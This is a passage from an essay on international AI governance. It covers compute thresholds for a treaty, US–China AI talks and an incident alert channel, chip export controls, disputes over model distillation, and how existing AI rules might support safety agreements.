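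The disclosure is a bigger problem for a treaty. Some proposals for international limits would have governments monitor every large chip cluster and prevent training above a certain amount of compute. The user backslashN called the figures "really bad news" for such plans, since dangerous models might soon need so little compute that an unmonitored cluster could train them. Nesov replied that this depends on which capability is dangerous. If a dangerous model once needed 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and better methods cut that by a factor of three, a secret project would still need 10<sup>26</sup>. Another commenter concluded that secret projects will be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Both points seem right, and together they favour limits that governments can lower as training becomes more efficient.

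OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Laboratories would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A limit on loss alone would therefore miss much of what could make a model dangerous.

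### Safety institutes and talks with China

Government testing bodies already cooperate. According to Open Philanthropy, governments set up a network of AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit in 2024 to share information on testing, and 16 companies signed safety commitments. One was China's Zhipu AI. The network first met that November, with nine countries and the EU as members, but not China. Its members have tested the same models together, partly to learn whether institutes in different countries get comparable results. The network has since replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science", which may make it easier for governments that dislike regulation to stay.

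China and the United States have dealt with each other directly on AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. President Trump and Xi discussed a regular AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. After the two leaders' September summit in Washington, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold talks in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the November agenda included exchanging methods for testing advanced models.

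The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That agreement is broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, though Bessent described no way to check compliance. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. So the two governments can agree on warnings and a few prohibitions while disagreeing about general rules.

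The alert channel requires relatively little of either side. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it does not require strategic trust, only recognition of shared vulnerabilities. Each government would gain from knowing whether an attack by AI agents was deliberate, so they face something closer to a coordination problem than a prisoners' dilemma. The channel could still fail. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff the new channel or what would follow an alert.

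### Chips and copied models

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip Chinese companies can buy with a licence. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. Washington has also restricted exports of finished models. In June, Anthropic announced that the department had lifted export controls on two of the company's models (Willison, 2026).

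Supporters of these controls think an American lead makes everyone safer, and Bessent called that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Beijing objects to measures that keep it from catching up. The controls could also make a later agreement harder to verify. Bessent said Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are building their own supply of chips. If so, American officials will be less able to use sales records to estimate China's computing power.

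The other dispute is over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models this way, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation "groundless".

Here the copyright splits do affect relations between the two powers. If a chatbot's answers have no human author, American law gives its provider no copyright in them. Companies must rely mostly on their terms of use, which are hard to enforce against someone in China. American developers also defend their training on other people's books as fair use, so they can't easily object to all training on someone else's text. Their best argument is that distillation produces a direct competitor, which weighed against fair use in *Ross*.

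The accusation damaged trust but did not end the talks. Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, twelve days later, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the alert system was easily achievable but would do little to reduce competition. That seems a fair assessment of what the two countries can do together while they distrust each other.

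### What carries over

Experience in writing AI rules can help with safety even where the rules differ. Engineers from rival countries already use the same terms for metadata in labelled pictures, and testers will need equally precise definitions of a "serious incident" or a "dangerous capability". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports a White House statement in September that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but a shared name is not enough for an alert channel, which also needs a definition of the events that call for an alert.

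Reporting habits should carry over more directly. A company that must tell California about an accident within 15 days has to keep logs and assign someone to review them, and the same records could support an international warning. Current deadlines range from an hour to 15 days, so a foreign government might hear of an accident too late to protect its own networks. Liability suits can also reveal incidents, although settlements often keep the details private.

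The capacity to enforce AI rules such as labelling is only partly useful for a safety agreement. China can make large platforms label content quickly, and the EU can fine a developer anywhere in the world that sells in Europe. Both tasks need officials who understand AI systems, and those officials could help to verify a safety agreement. But enforcing labelling rules is not evidence that either would let foreign inspectors into a military data centre.

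The tolerance that territorial law allows does not extend to AI safety. The United States can ignore a Chinese ruling on who owns a picture, but no country can ignore a model trained abroad that is capable of attacking its hospitals. Market pressure is also much weaker for safety. A company that wants European customers must follow the EU's safety duties, but those duties generally begin when it offers a model in Europe, and they exempt systems used only for military purposes. A government building a secret model for its own army would not need access to the European market.
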